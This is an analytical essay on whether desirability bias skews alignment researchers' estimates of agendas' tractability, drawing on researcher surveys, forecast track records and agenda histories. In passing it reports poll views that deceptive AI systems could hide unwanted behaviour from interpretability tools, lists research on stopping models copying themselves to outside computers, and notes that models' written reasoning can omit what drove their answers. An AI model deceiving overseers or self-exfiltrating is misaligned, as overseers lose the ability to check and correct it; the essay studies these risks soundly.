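Other researchers may consider it much worse to overrate a flawed method than to underrate a sound one, because the first error may lead people to deploy a dangerous system, while the second may only delay the method's use. They may therefore prefer to give low estimates. If a researcher believes 30% but reports 15% to be safe, her judgment is not biased, but the funder still gets a poor estimate. If she comes to believe the 15%, she has the reverse of desirability bias.

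Pessimists may defend their conclusions as stubbornly as optimists do. Violet Hour, a commenter on the EA Forum, sees plenty of incentives to reach more optimistic conclusions, but does not expect people who became pessimistic through faulty reasoning to welcome correction. It is hard for anyone to accept that they could have done better at something they care about.

Underconfidence is a separate problem that can look like optimism. One reader of Herd's essay reported scoring as quite underconfident on a calibration quiz and said that lower confidence had felt safer. If an agenda has a 10% chance of success, an underconfident researcher might estimate 25% because she hesitates to say that failure is nearly certain.

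We can't tell from these motives which way the field leans, because nobody knows how strong each one is or how many researchers have it. Even if opposing motives were equally strong and equally common, their effects might not cancel out. Suppose half the field wants an agenda to succeed and half wants it to fail, and each wish acts at all five stages with the same strength. If the justified estimate were 20%, the hopeful half would reach 43% and the other half about 8%, for an average of 25%. If the justified estimate were 80%, the average would fall to about 75%.

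The direction of the bias therefore has to be measured, and Little's proof means that comparing estimates with affiliations will not be enough. An average could also hide differences between researchers. Most participants in the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues showed some wishful thinking, but some showed the opposite, and participants' scores in the two halves of the trials had a correlation of about 0.5. If alignment researchers differ as consistently, a field with no average bias could still contain many people whose estimates are reliably too high or too low, and a funder who consulted only three of them could be badly misled in either direction.

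## What surveys of alignment researchers show

Surveys of alignment researchers provide more direct evidence than clinical trials or conference papers, because respondents judge alignment work itself. In the most useful survey, research areas rated as more important also tended to be rated as more tractable. Desirability bias would produce this pattern, but so would several other things. No published survey appears to compare researchers' views of their own agendas with other people's views of the same agendas.

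### Rating importance and tractability separately

O'Brien and colleagues ran their survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, between December 2024 and March 2025. They split technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 sub-areas in 20 categories. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 rated at least one sub-area. Respondents chose the categories that matched their expertise, then rated the sub-areas within them, skipping any they did not know well.

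Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about each sub-area, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The importance statement was that solving the sub-area's core problems and using the solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that about $10 million of extra investment over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements".

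Naming a sum and a period removes much of the ambiguity in the word "tractability", but the ratings measure agreement rather than expected progress. A respondent who is certain of a modest advance might agree more strongly than one who thinks a breakthrough is likely but not certain. The ratings therefore can't be converted into the share of the problem that $10 million would solve.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each sub-area's average importance and tractability ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They excluded 29 sub-areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question, which left 76. The table shows five that belong to agendas described at the start, and each average in it comes from 6 to 11 ratings.

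| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 14.35 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Embedded agency, a topic in agent foundations | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis, a part of interpretability | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

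Practical work on testing and monitoring AI systems took most of the top places in the ranking, and theories of how neural networks learn came last. The highest score, 21.25, went to forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow, but only three people rated its importance and four its tractability. Two kinds of interpretability research ranked 13th and 60th, so a single rating for "interpretability" would have been of little use to a funder. The list had no separate entry for automated alignment research.

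### The link between the two ratings

O'Brien and colleagues did not report how closely the two ratings were related, but the average ratings in their published table imply a correlation of about 0.51 between importance and tractability across the 76 sub-areas. A sub-area rated one point higher in importance was, on average, rated about 0.38 points higher in tractability.

The correlation depends somewhat on which sub-areas the calculation includes. The three sub-areas rated least promising all concern the theory of deep learning, and each had only three ratings per question. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.44. The table gives this and three other versions, all calculated from the same published averages.

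| Sub-areas compared | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 0.51 |
| All except the three with the lowest promise | 73 | 0.44 |
| All, but only with others in the same category | 76 | 0.27 |
| Those with at least seven ratings on both questions | 32 | 0.73 |
| Those with at least seven ratings, but only with others in the same category | 32 | 0.58 |

Important research may in fact tend to be more tractable. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon received average ratings of 4.67 for importance and 4.33 for tractability. The clear danger makes this work important and gives researchers something definite to measure. Research on the theory of deep learning is further from any particular harm, and its results may be harder to recognise as progress within two years.

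Differences in how generously people rate could also produce a correlation. Suppose two categories are equally good, but people who tend to tick "strongly agree" rate the first and people who tend to tick "neutral" rate the second. The first category would average about 5 on both questions and the second about 3, even if nobody's view of importance affected their view of tractability. This could easily happen here, because different people rated different categories.

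Comparing sub-areas only within the same category removes most of the effect of generous raters, since largely the same people rated them. The correlation then drops from 0.51 to 0.27. But among the better-sampled sub-areas it is still 0.58, so generous raters probably don't explain the whole correlation.

Small samples can distort the result in either direction. If three people rate a sub-area and one of them changes her answer from 3 to 5, the average rises by 0.67 points. If enthusiasm leads her to raise her answers to both questions, the correlation gets stronger, while random differences between her two answers weaken it. The correlation is higher among the 32 sub-areas with more ratings, which suggests that small samples mostly weakened the correlation rather than produced it. However, those 32 sub-areas come from only seven categories and include none from cybersecurity, where respondents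 rated several problems as important but hard to make progress on.

The ratings could also reflect a halo effect, in which a good overall impression of something influences ratings of its separate qualities. A respondent who admires the papers on an agenda might rate it highly on every question, whether or not she wants it to succeed. Desirability bias is narrower, and would lead her to overrate an agenda's tractability because she wants the benefits of solving its problem. Both could be present, and the published averages can't separate them or show whether the people who rated a sub-area high on importance also rated it high on tractability.

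### Important but hard

Many respondents rated importance and tractability differently. Access control, which means limiting who can reach a model and how, averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Preventing a model from copying itself to outside computers averaged 4.00 and 2.75, and securing the supply chain for hardware and software averaged 4.57 and 3.00. Eliciting latent knowledge averaged one point higher for importance than for tractability. Some sub-areas had the opposite pattern. Research on the computational limits of transformers, the design behind most large language models, averaged 2.33 for importance and 3.67 for tractability.

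These cases are evidence against a bias so strong that anything important looks easy. They don't rule out a moderate one, because respondents might have rated access control as even less tractable if they had thought it less important. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that most of these problems need larger programmes over several years. A low rating may therefore mean that $10 million is too little rather than that the problem is hopeless.

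Any bias would matter more for the promise score than for tractability alone, because the score multiplies the two ratings and would count importance twice. Suppose, as an extreme case, that importance caused the entire link, so that each point of importance above the average raised a sub-area's tractability rating by 0.38. Removing that effect would lower the top score from 21.25 to about 19.0. The first six sub-areas would keep their order, and they would stay ahead of the rest because they rated highly on both questions.

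This check covers only bias that comes from importance, not bias from taste or stake. If taste or stake led every respondent to add half a point to the tractability of every sub-area they rated, every average would be half a point too high, but the correlation would not change. The check therefore can't show whether researchers favour their own work.

### Experts on their own fields

The way O'Brien and colleagues chose respondents makes it a serious possibility that people favoured their own fields. The team first invited researchers who had been lead authors on key publications in each sub-area, and later wrote to more experts in categories with few replies. It also encouraged people to rate only what they knew well. The answers were therefore informed, but many respondents were probably rating fields in which they had a stake, with few outsiders for comparison.

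Respondents also had a reason to exaggerate. They read on the introductory page that the results would help guide funders, so a high rating might bring money to their field. Someone who thought $10 million would achieve little could still have ticked "agree". Such an answer would be strategic rather than a result of desirability bias, but both would affect the averages in the same way.

The survey was anonymous, so O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether experts favoured their own areas. They hoped that asking everyone to stay within their expertise would make any bias more uniform. A uniform bias would make every sub-area look too tractable but leave the ranking intact. But the bias may not have been uniform, since some fields depend much more on grants than others. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask respondents to name their fields.

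Of the 53 respondents, 52 gave at least one sub-area a 4 or 5 on both questions. O'Brien and colleagues see this as a strong signal that funders have good opportunities. But one would expect this result if people rated several sub-areas in fields they had chosen to work in, so it is weak evidence of how good those opportunities are.

But familiarity did not always lead to high ratings. The six sub-areas of theoretical foundations and provable safety averaged about 3.0 (neutral) for tractability. The few people who rated theories of deep learning gave them averages of about 2.3 for importance and 2.8 for tractability. Either these respondents did not overrate their fields, or their unbiased ratings would have been very low.

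Respondents also disagreed sharply about some agendas. Twelve people rated the tractability of work on AI systems whose safety can be verified mathematically, and their ratings had a variance of 2.97. An even spread across the five options would have given a variance of about 2.2, so many must have chosen answers near the ends of the scale. Respondents were similarly divided on feature and circuit analysis but mostly agreed about the validation of interpretability methods. The disagreements may have been between supporters who work on a method and sceptics who do not, but experts without a stake could disagree just as much. If the survey had recorded respondents' own fields, someone could have checked whether the supporters tended to work on the methods they rated highly.

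### Enthusiasm and doubt in 2024

An earlier survey asked more directly which agendas researchers favoured. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) analysed answers from about 125 alignment researchers for AE Studio, an organisation with its own alignment agenda. They recruited nearly all respondents through a post on LessWrong, a forum popular in the field, and offered to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible participant.

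Researchers were most enthusiastic about evaluations, which test what models can and will do, and about interpretability. Methods for controlling or adjusting models, such as removing deceptive behaviour, ranked next, followed by getting AI to solve alignment. Theoretical work ranked last. O'Brien and colleagues later found a similar preference for practical testing over theory. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because both groups would have read many of the same papers, and some people may have answered both surveys.

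Berg and colleagues asked researchers how promising each direction was, without separating how much good it would do from how likely it was to work. A researcher could call interpretability promising because she expects it to succeed, or because success would be so valuable that even a small chance is worth pursuing. The answers are therefore closer to a measure of overall attractiveness than to one of tractability.

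The same researchers generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that existing agendas covered the range of plausible approaches well. This is consistent with their enthusiasm, since someone can think interpretability is the best option available and still expect it to fall short. Their doubts count against a simple form of wishful thinking, because they presumably want alignment solved more than almost anyone. But these doubts concerned the field as a whole, and each researcher could still have been too hopeful about her own part of it.

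On another question, researchers were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected their colleagues to be. "Significant progress" is an easier target than "solving alignment", so the same people can look optimistic or pessimistic depending on which one they are asked about.

Berg and colleagues suspect evaluations and interpretability are popular because researchers can quickly make tangible, measurable and prestigious progress on them. If so, some of the enthusiasm reflects what is rewarding to work on rather than what would solve the problem. But quick, measurable progress is also a good reason to call an agenda tractable in the short term, so the preference may not be a mistake. AE Studio has a stake in this explanation, because it favours neglected approaches and expects respondents would have put most of them in the unpopular theory group.

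The survey also contains some evidence that temperament affects views on agendas. Respondents completed personality and moral-values questionnaires, and an algorithm predicted their views on alignment from their scores better than chance. Self-control was the most useful score for predicting how promising respondents found methods for controlling AI. People who put less weight on future rewards tended to be slightly keener on theoretical work, with a correlation of 0.19. But the researchers tested many relationships without specific hypotheses, and about three in 100 unrelated pairs of measures would show a link this strong by chance. Even a real link would not show that temperament led anyone to overestimate an agenda's chances.

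About 18% of respondents were leading an alignment organisation or helping to lead one, and some of them were clustered at the very optimistic end. The questions measured general optimism, such as whether respondents saw the glass as half full, rather than optimism about alignment. Optimists may be more likely to start organisations, or running one successfully may make people more optimistic. Leaders also tend to have the most at stake, so if they gave higher estimates for their own agendas, it would be hard to separate the effect of temperament from that of stake.

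In Berg and colleagues' survey, only about 40% of respondents had been involved in the field for two years or more. Many of the rest probably had little effort or reputation tied to a particular agenda. Comparing newcomers with veterans on the same agenda might therefore hint at how a growing stake affects researchers' estimates, although veterans also know more, and people who lost faith in the agenda may have left. Berg and colleagues released the anonymised data, but their write-up does not break down views of each agenda by who works on it.

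### AI researchers outside alignment

Researchers in other parts of AI have less reason to want a particular alignment agenda to succeed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an AI Impacts survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. In one set of questions, respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system may deliver exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. They then said how important this problem was, how valuable it was to work on it today, and how hard it was.

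| Question | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| How important is the problem? | Very important | 41% |
| | Among the most important in the field | 13% |
| How hard is it compared with other problems in AI? | Harder | 36% |
| | Much harder | 21% |

Despite these answers, respondents did not generally think that working on alignment today was more valuable than working on other AI problems. They may have thought that the problem's difficulty offset its importance, that the work could wait until AI systems were more advanced, or that enough people were already doing it. The question about value combines all these considerations, so it can't be used as a measure of tractability.

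A majority of these researchers called the problem important and a majority called it harder than others, but these totals don't establish that they avoided the pattern in the 2025 survey. If 54% called it important and 57% called it harder, the overlap could be anywhere from 11% to 54% of respondents, so those who thought it important might still have been the ones who thought it easier.

The answers also can't serve as a baseline for measuring alignment researchers' optimism. Grace and colleagues asked how the whole alignment problem compares with other problems in AI, while O'Brien and colleagues asked what $10 million would achieve in one sub-area. An alignment researcher could, without contradiction, call alignment much harder than most AI problems and still think that $10 million would produce measurable progress on debate. Estimating the effect of having a stake would require asking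 both groups the same question about the same agenda.

In the same survey, about 70% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research higher priority than it does now. The question used a broad definition of safety, with examples such as interpretability and policy research, so support for AI safety in general need not mean that respondents expect much from technical work on alignment.

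### Leaders' views in 2026

In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before a summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Each respondent could choose up to three of 14 fields as most in need of significantly more resources. About 15% chose technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth, well behind policy and advocacy.

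The question was about where to put additional resources, so this result may not reflect pessimism about alignment agendas. Respondents may have thought that technical research already received plenty. Attendees also broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talented people rather than money. If they were right, an extra $10 million might achieve less than researchers expect, however good their ideas are, because too few people would be available to carry them out.

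The respondents were not representative of the field. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people who largely shared an outlook and recommended memos by prominent members of the same circle. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos received attention, and that many people probably answered the survey before reading the memos. People who consider AI a serious danger are more likely to attend such a summit, which is another selection effect.

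In memos written for the summit, attendees disagreed about automated alignment research. Some considered it a viable strategy, while others asked how it differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. Supporters have a reason to want it to work, since AI agents might then solve problems that people could not solve in time. But the memos contain only opinions and do not show whether wanting it to work raised anyone's estimate. Sceptics may have reached their own view because of other commitments.

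The plan could also fail for reasons unrelated to its supporters' wishes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that agents that share a model's weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, even if none of them is trying to sabotage the research. A thousand papers that seem to support a method could therefore rest on one mistaken assumption. A researcher who treated them as independent results would be far too confident, even if she had no preference about the outcome.

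### Polls on s-risk and interpretability

The closest thing to a comparison between specialists and others is a small set of polls from mid-2026. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that tries to make AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, put statements about alignment to a panel of 14 researchers and then to readers of the EA Forum. Respondents were asked to treat forward-looking statements as covering roughly the next two years, unless otherwise stated.

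CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84% of forum respondents agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel was almost evenly split, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One panellist thought that developers could prevent the problem with reasonable precautions during training, while another expected an arms race between the tools and the systems. The panel was not mainly interpretability researchers, so a stake in those tools probably doesn't explain the difference.

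Most of the panellists focused on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They leaned towards agreeing that additional work on s-risks from AI was more important than additional work on existential risks (an average of +1.2, compared with −1.2 among forum respondents). The panellists disagreed with one another more about this than about any other statement, and CaML suggests that this may partly reflect what each of them works on. People who think s-risks matter most are also more likely to choose to study them, so the difference need not be a bias.

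The panel was much less positive about how the research was going. Like the forum respondents, it leaned towards disagreeing that s-risk research was on track and making good progress. Only 3 of the 73 forum respondents agreed. Some respondents cited a lack of clear feedback and the difficulty of defining progress. A group with many s-risk specialists therefore valued the work highly without claiming that it was going well.

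This is weak evidence that researchers can value an agenda highly without becoming optimistic about it. The statement was about progress so far, not what more money would achieve. A specialist who wants more funding may also have a reason to report slow progress, because it makes the need look greater. 14 people are also too few to represent the field, especially since, as one commenter observed, nearly half of them seemed to work mainly on non-human welfare or extreme suffering.

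The wording of the polls makes the answers even harder to interpret. Another commenter said his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how CaML defined its terms. For example, one statement was that benchmarks would become useless, and he wanted to know what share of benchmarks it meant and how useless they had to be. CaML acknowledges that people read several terms differently, and that an answer in the middle of the scale could mean either a neutral opinion or no idea.

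## How accurate AI researchers' forecasts have been

If wishes distort forecasts, forecasters should err towards outcomes they want and away from outcomes they fear. Forecasts of AI capabilities are the best test of this, because many can now be checked against what happened. Most of the recent ones were too low, and the errors don't clearly follow what the forecasters wanted.

### Reading a wish from an error

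Suppose AI systems end the year with a score of 60% on a benchmark, a standard test. Forecasters who wanted fast progress had predicted 50% on average, and those who feared it had predicted 40%. Both averages were too low, perhaps because the groups misjudged the same trend, but that shared error isn't evidence for or against wishful thinking. Wishful thinking would show up as the 10-point gap between the groups.

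Expectations also affect wishes. A person who expects AI to advance quickly has more reason to fear it, so fearful people may predict faster progress than hopeful people, which would hide any wishful thinking. Some people also have conflicting wishes. A researcher who has publicly warned that dangerous AI is close may dread its arrival but want to be proved right.

AI researchers also differ in how fast they want AI to progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 27% the current pace and 39% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

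Because opinion was so divided in 2023, desirability bias would have shifted forecasts in both directions and partly cancelled out in the average. Grace and colleagues released their anonymised data, so an analyst could check whether respondents who wanted faster progress also expected it sooner, provided enough people answered both questions.

### Forecasters' own lifetimes

Many people would like to live to see human-level AI, so a wishful forecaster might predict that it will arrive within her lifetime. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a version of this idea called the Maes–Garreau law, according to which people predict that a technology they hope for will arrive just before they would otherwise die. They compared the dates in a collection of 95 AI predictions with the forecasters' life expectancies and found no such pattern.

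This counts against the law but not against every kind of wishful forecasting. A 30-year-old who moves her forecast for human-level AI from 60 years away to 30 can now expect to live to see it, but the new date is not close to the end of her expected lifespan. Comparing forecasters of different ages would be a better test. If a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old have the same evidence pointing to a date 30 years away, only the older one needs an earlier date to expect to see it happen. Wishful thinking should therefore lead older forecasters to give earlier dates than younger ones with the same knowledge.

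Armstrong and Sotala found little difference in accuracy between experts and non-experts, but suspected that experts who volunteer predictions differ from those who answer a poll. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a follow-up that Armstrong posted for Sotala, cites one piece of evidence, a 1973 poll in which Donald Michie asked 63 experts working in or around AI when it would reach the level of an adult human. Only 17 said within about 20 years, 20 said 50 years, and 26 said more than 50. These dates were much later than those experts had volunteered.

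Researchers volunteered some of the most famous early forecasts, and the dates they gave were far too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes Herbert Simon predicting in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Both men were founders of the field and had a large stake in it, but the archive leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't show how often people with a stake were wrong.

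One reader in *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a page of reader comments on the blog Astral Codex Ten, used to believe that people predicted AGI too early because they wanted to live to see it. The reader now thinks the bias made predictions too late, and discusses social pressure as a possible cause, but admits that this is hard to disprove. Social pressure would not necessarily be desirability bias, because a forecaster may give a late date to avoid sounding foolish without wanting AI to arrive late.

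### Three surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts asked AI researchers similar questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and separately asked the same about every occupation. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each a 50% chance of happening.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
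| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for AI that can do every task moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers' hopes probably didn't change much in the 14 months between the last two surveys, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out during that time. If a year of news can move the date by 13 years, nobody could detect a shift of two or three years caused by desirability bias just by comparing surveys.

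The wording of the questions made an even larger difference. An AI that can do every task can presumably do every job, but in 2023 respondents' forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. The format of the answers also mattered. Half the respondents gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities, and their answers implied a 50% chance of AI doing every task within 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. Comparing hopeful and fearful forecasters would therefore be useful only if both groups had answered the same question in the same format.

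Analysts' choices also affect the published dates. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a curve to each respondent's few answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. AI Impacts itself treats the forecasts as rough estimates.

People with strong wishes about AI probably didn't dominate the surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and that most participants were paid. About 15% of those invited took part, and only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may still overrepresent optimists.

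### Milestones that came early

Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey. The 2016 respondents therefore seem to have been too hopeful about many tasks, but this only compares forecasts with other forecasts, so the later respondents could be wrong instead.

AI has advanced in mathematics much faster than researchers forecast. Respondents to a 2023 survey expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, less than three years after the survey, though formal validation could take several years. By October, it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

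Grace and colleagues also asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could fully automate. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, with 91 mentions, compared with 77 for the sciences and 56 for healthcare practitioners. Respondents may have wanted to believe that their own kind of work was special. But they also knew its difficulties better than those of other jobs, and some may have reasoned that people would need AI researchers until everything else was automated.

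The same survey roughly compares each respondent's own area of AI with AI as a whole. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their area had covered since they joined it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years until human-level performance in their own area, compared with 24 years for all tasks. A single area should usually reach human level before all of them do, so the difference is not evidence that respondents were biased toward optimism about their own work.

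### Scores for 2025

Forecasts for a single year are easier to score. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the predictions of 421 people with what happened by the end of 2025. Most had professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Views like these are common among people who work on AI safety.

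| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning research (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
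| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

If most of these forecasters feared rapid progress, wishful thinking should have made them underestimate dangerous abilities, and some results fit that prediction. Their largest benchmark error was on hacking, where their forecast was 20 points too low. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from "medium" to "high" for its models' potential to help someone make biological, chemical or similar weapons, which it did. Wishful thinking could also explain why they expected about three times as many Americans to worry about technology as actually did, since people who fear AI may well want the public to share their concern.

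Other results fit desirability bias less well. The same people overestimated progress on fixing software and were almost exactly right about mathematics. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI's rating for cyberattacks would increase and a 65% chance that its rating for models acting on their own would, and both increased. Epoch AI also found reasons for the errors that don't involve desire. Many respondents thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. People who spend their days thinking about AI may also overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

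Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 generally predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. A more direct test for wishful thinking would compare the most and least fearful respondents among those who expected the same date, because this would separate fear from the expectation that causes it.

Lucky timing may have improved the scores. Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open (30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025). Anyone who answered after the announcement could have known that the best score on FrontierMath had risen from 2% to 24%.

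### Experts and company leaders up to 2026

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, according to Grace and colleagues. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on other questions, gave 0.38%. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but the institute has since asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public about nearer events.

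*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, and a 10% chance by 2027. One event can't prove a 10% forecast wrong, since events given that chance should happen a tenth of the time. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers, so being closer to the field doesn't seem to have made experts much more hopeful on this question.

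Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The table shows some of the forecasts he checked.

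| Measure | Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
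| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a problem such as a Millennium problem | AI researchers, in December 2024 | About 2054 | Apparently solved in September 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still much too low. He overestimated in one case, predicting that leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, though the likely outcome was within his range. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now.

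He gives two reasons for his low forecasts, neither of which involves desire. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so he often predicted something between the fast and slow trends. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores can rise from a low base. A score that doubles every three months goes from 2% to 32% in a year. A forecaster who sees it rise from 2% to 4% in the first quarter and expects two more points every quarter will predict 10%.

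The same acceleration affected nearly all of these misses, so counting them as independent evidence would exaggerate how much the record shows about anyone's judgment. If progress had stalled in 2025, many of the same forecasts would have been too high, and the same people might now look like wishful thinkers.

Todd judges that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario whose authors warn that rapid progress could be catastrophic. Overall, they slightly overestimated the pace of progress, whereas wishful thinking would have led them to underestimate it. They were too low on revenue, forecasting $38 billion a year for the largest AI company when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. However, they may fear rapid progress partly because they expect it, and the scenario showed the course of events they considered most likely, which was earlier than their median forecast.

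Company leaders fit the wishful pattern better, since they have the most to gain from fast progress and were the only group that Todd found too optimistic. But they may also privately expect less than they claim and exaggerate to attract investors and staff. Their error was small. According to Todd, someone who expected whatever leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well. Leaders can see their companies' unreleased models, which may have improved their forecasts more than any bias worsened them.

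AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judges prominent predictions more harshly. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, a gold medal for AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses included claims by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI about what AI would do by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most publicised predictions, which are probably bolder than most, and counts a forecast as a miss even if it comes true a few months late. Todd's more favourable judgment allows for such delays.

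### From AI's abilities to alignment

Nearly all these forecasts concern what AI will be able to do, and forecasts about alignment may not have the same errors. Benchmarks have numerical scores and past trends to extrapolate, while alignment agendas often have neither. An alignment researcher may also want AI's abilities to grow slowly, so that there is more time, but her own agenda to advance quickly. If hope biases both forecasts, she should underestimate AI's progress and overestimate her agenda's. If she instead tends to underestimate change, both forecasts should be too low. Scoring the same people on both kinds of question could show which explanation fits better.

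Misjudging AI's pace can still distort an estimate of an agenda's chances. Suppose a researcher started a 15-year agenda in 2025 and expects human-level AI in 2047, which would leave her seven years to spare. If it arrives in 2032 instead, she will finish eight years late, even though she estimated the work correctly. Faster AI could also speed up her research, so it could raise or lower her chances overall.

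The 2023 survey contains one of the few forecasts of alignment progress that can soon be checked. Grace and colleagues asked whether users of typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. They meant that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could understand.

| Judged chance | Share of respondents |
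|---|---|
| Very unlikely (below 10%) | 26% |
| Unlikely (10–40%) | 35% |
| About even | 20% |
| Likely (60–90%) | 15% |
| Very likely (above 90%) | 5% |

The average forecast was about 36%, taking the middle of each range. Most respondents presumably wanted to understand AI systems, yet three times as many thought this unlikely as thought it likely. They were more hopeful about a later and easier goal. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

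As of December 2026, the doubters look likely to be right. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out what led to the answer, and interpretability tools can't yet give ordinary users a reliable account of what did. Researchers have until 2028 to change this. Even then, scoring the forecast will take judgement, because the question doesn't specify how often the explanations must be correct or how to check them. Since most respondents did not work on interpretability, their answers also can't show whether interpretability researchers were more hopeful.

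## How favoured agendas fared

No benchmark measures whether an alignment agenda has succeeded, so the nearest substitute is to compare what its supporters wrote at the time with what happened later. Four agendas have a long enough written record for this: the mathematical work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), OpenAI's Superalignment plan, interpretability with sparse autoencoders, and learning from human feedback. Supporters of the first three were too hopeful about at least part of their work. But several acknowledged this publicly within about three years, so they can't have been ignoring bad news altogether.

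### MIRI's mathematical work

According to MIRI (2024), its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013. In December 2014, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein.

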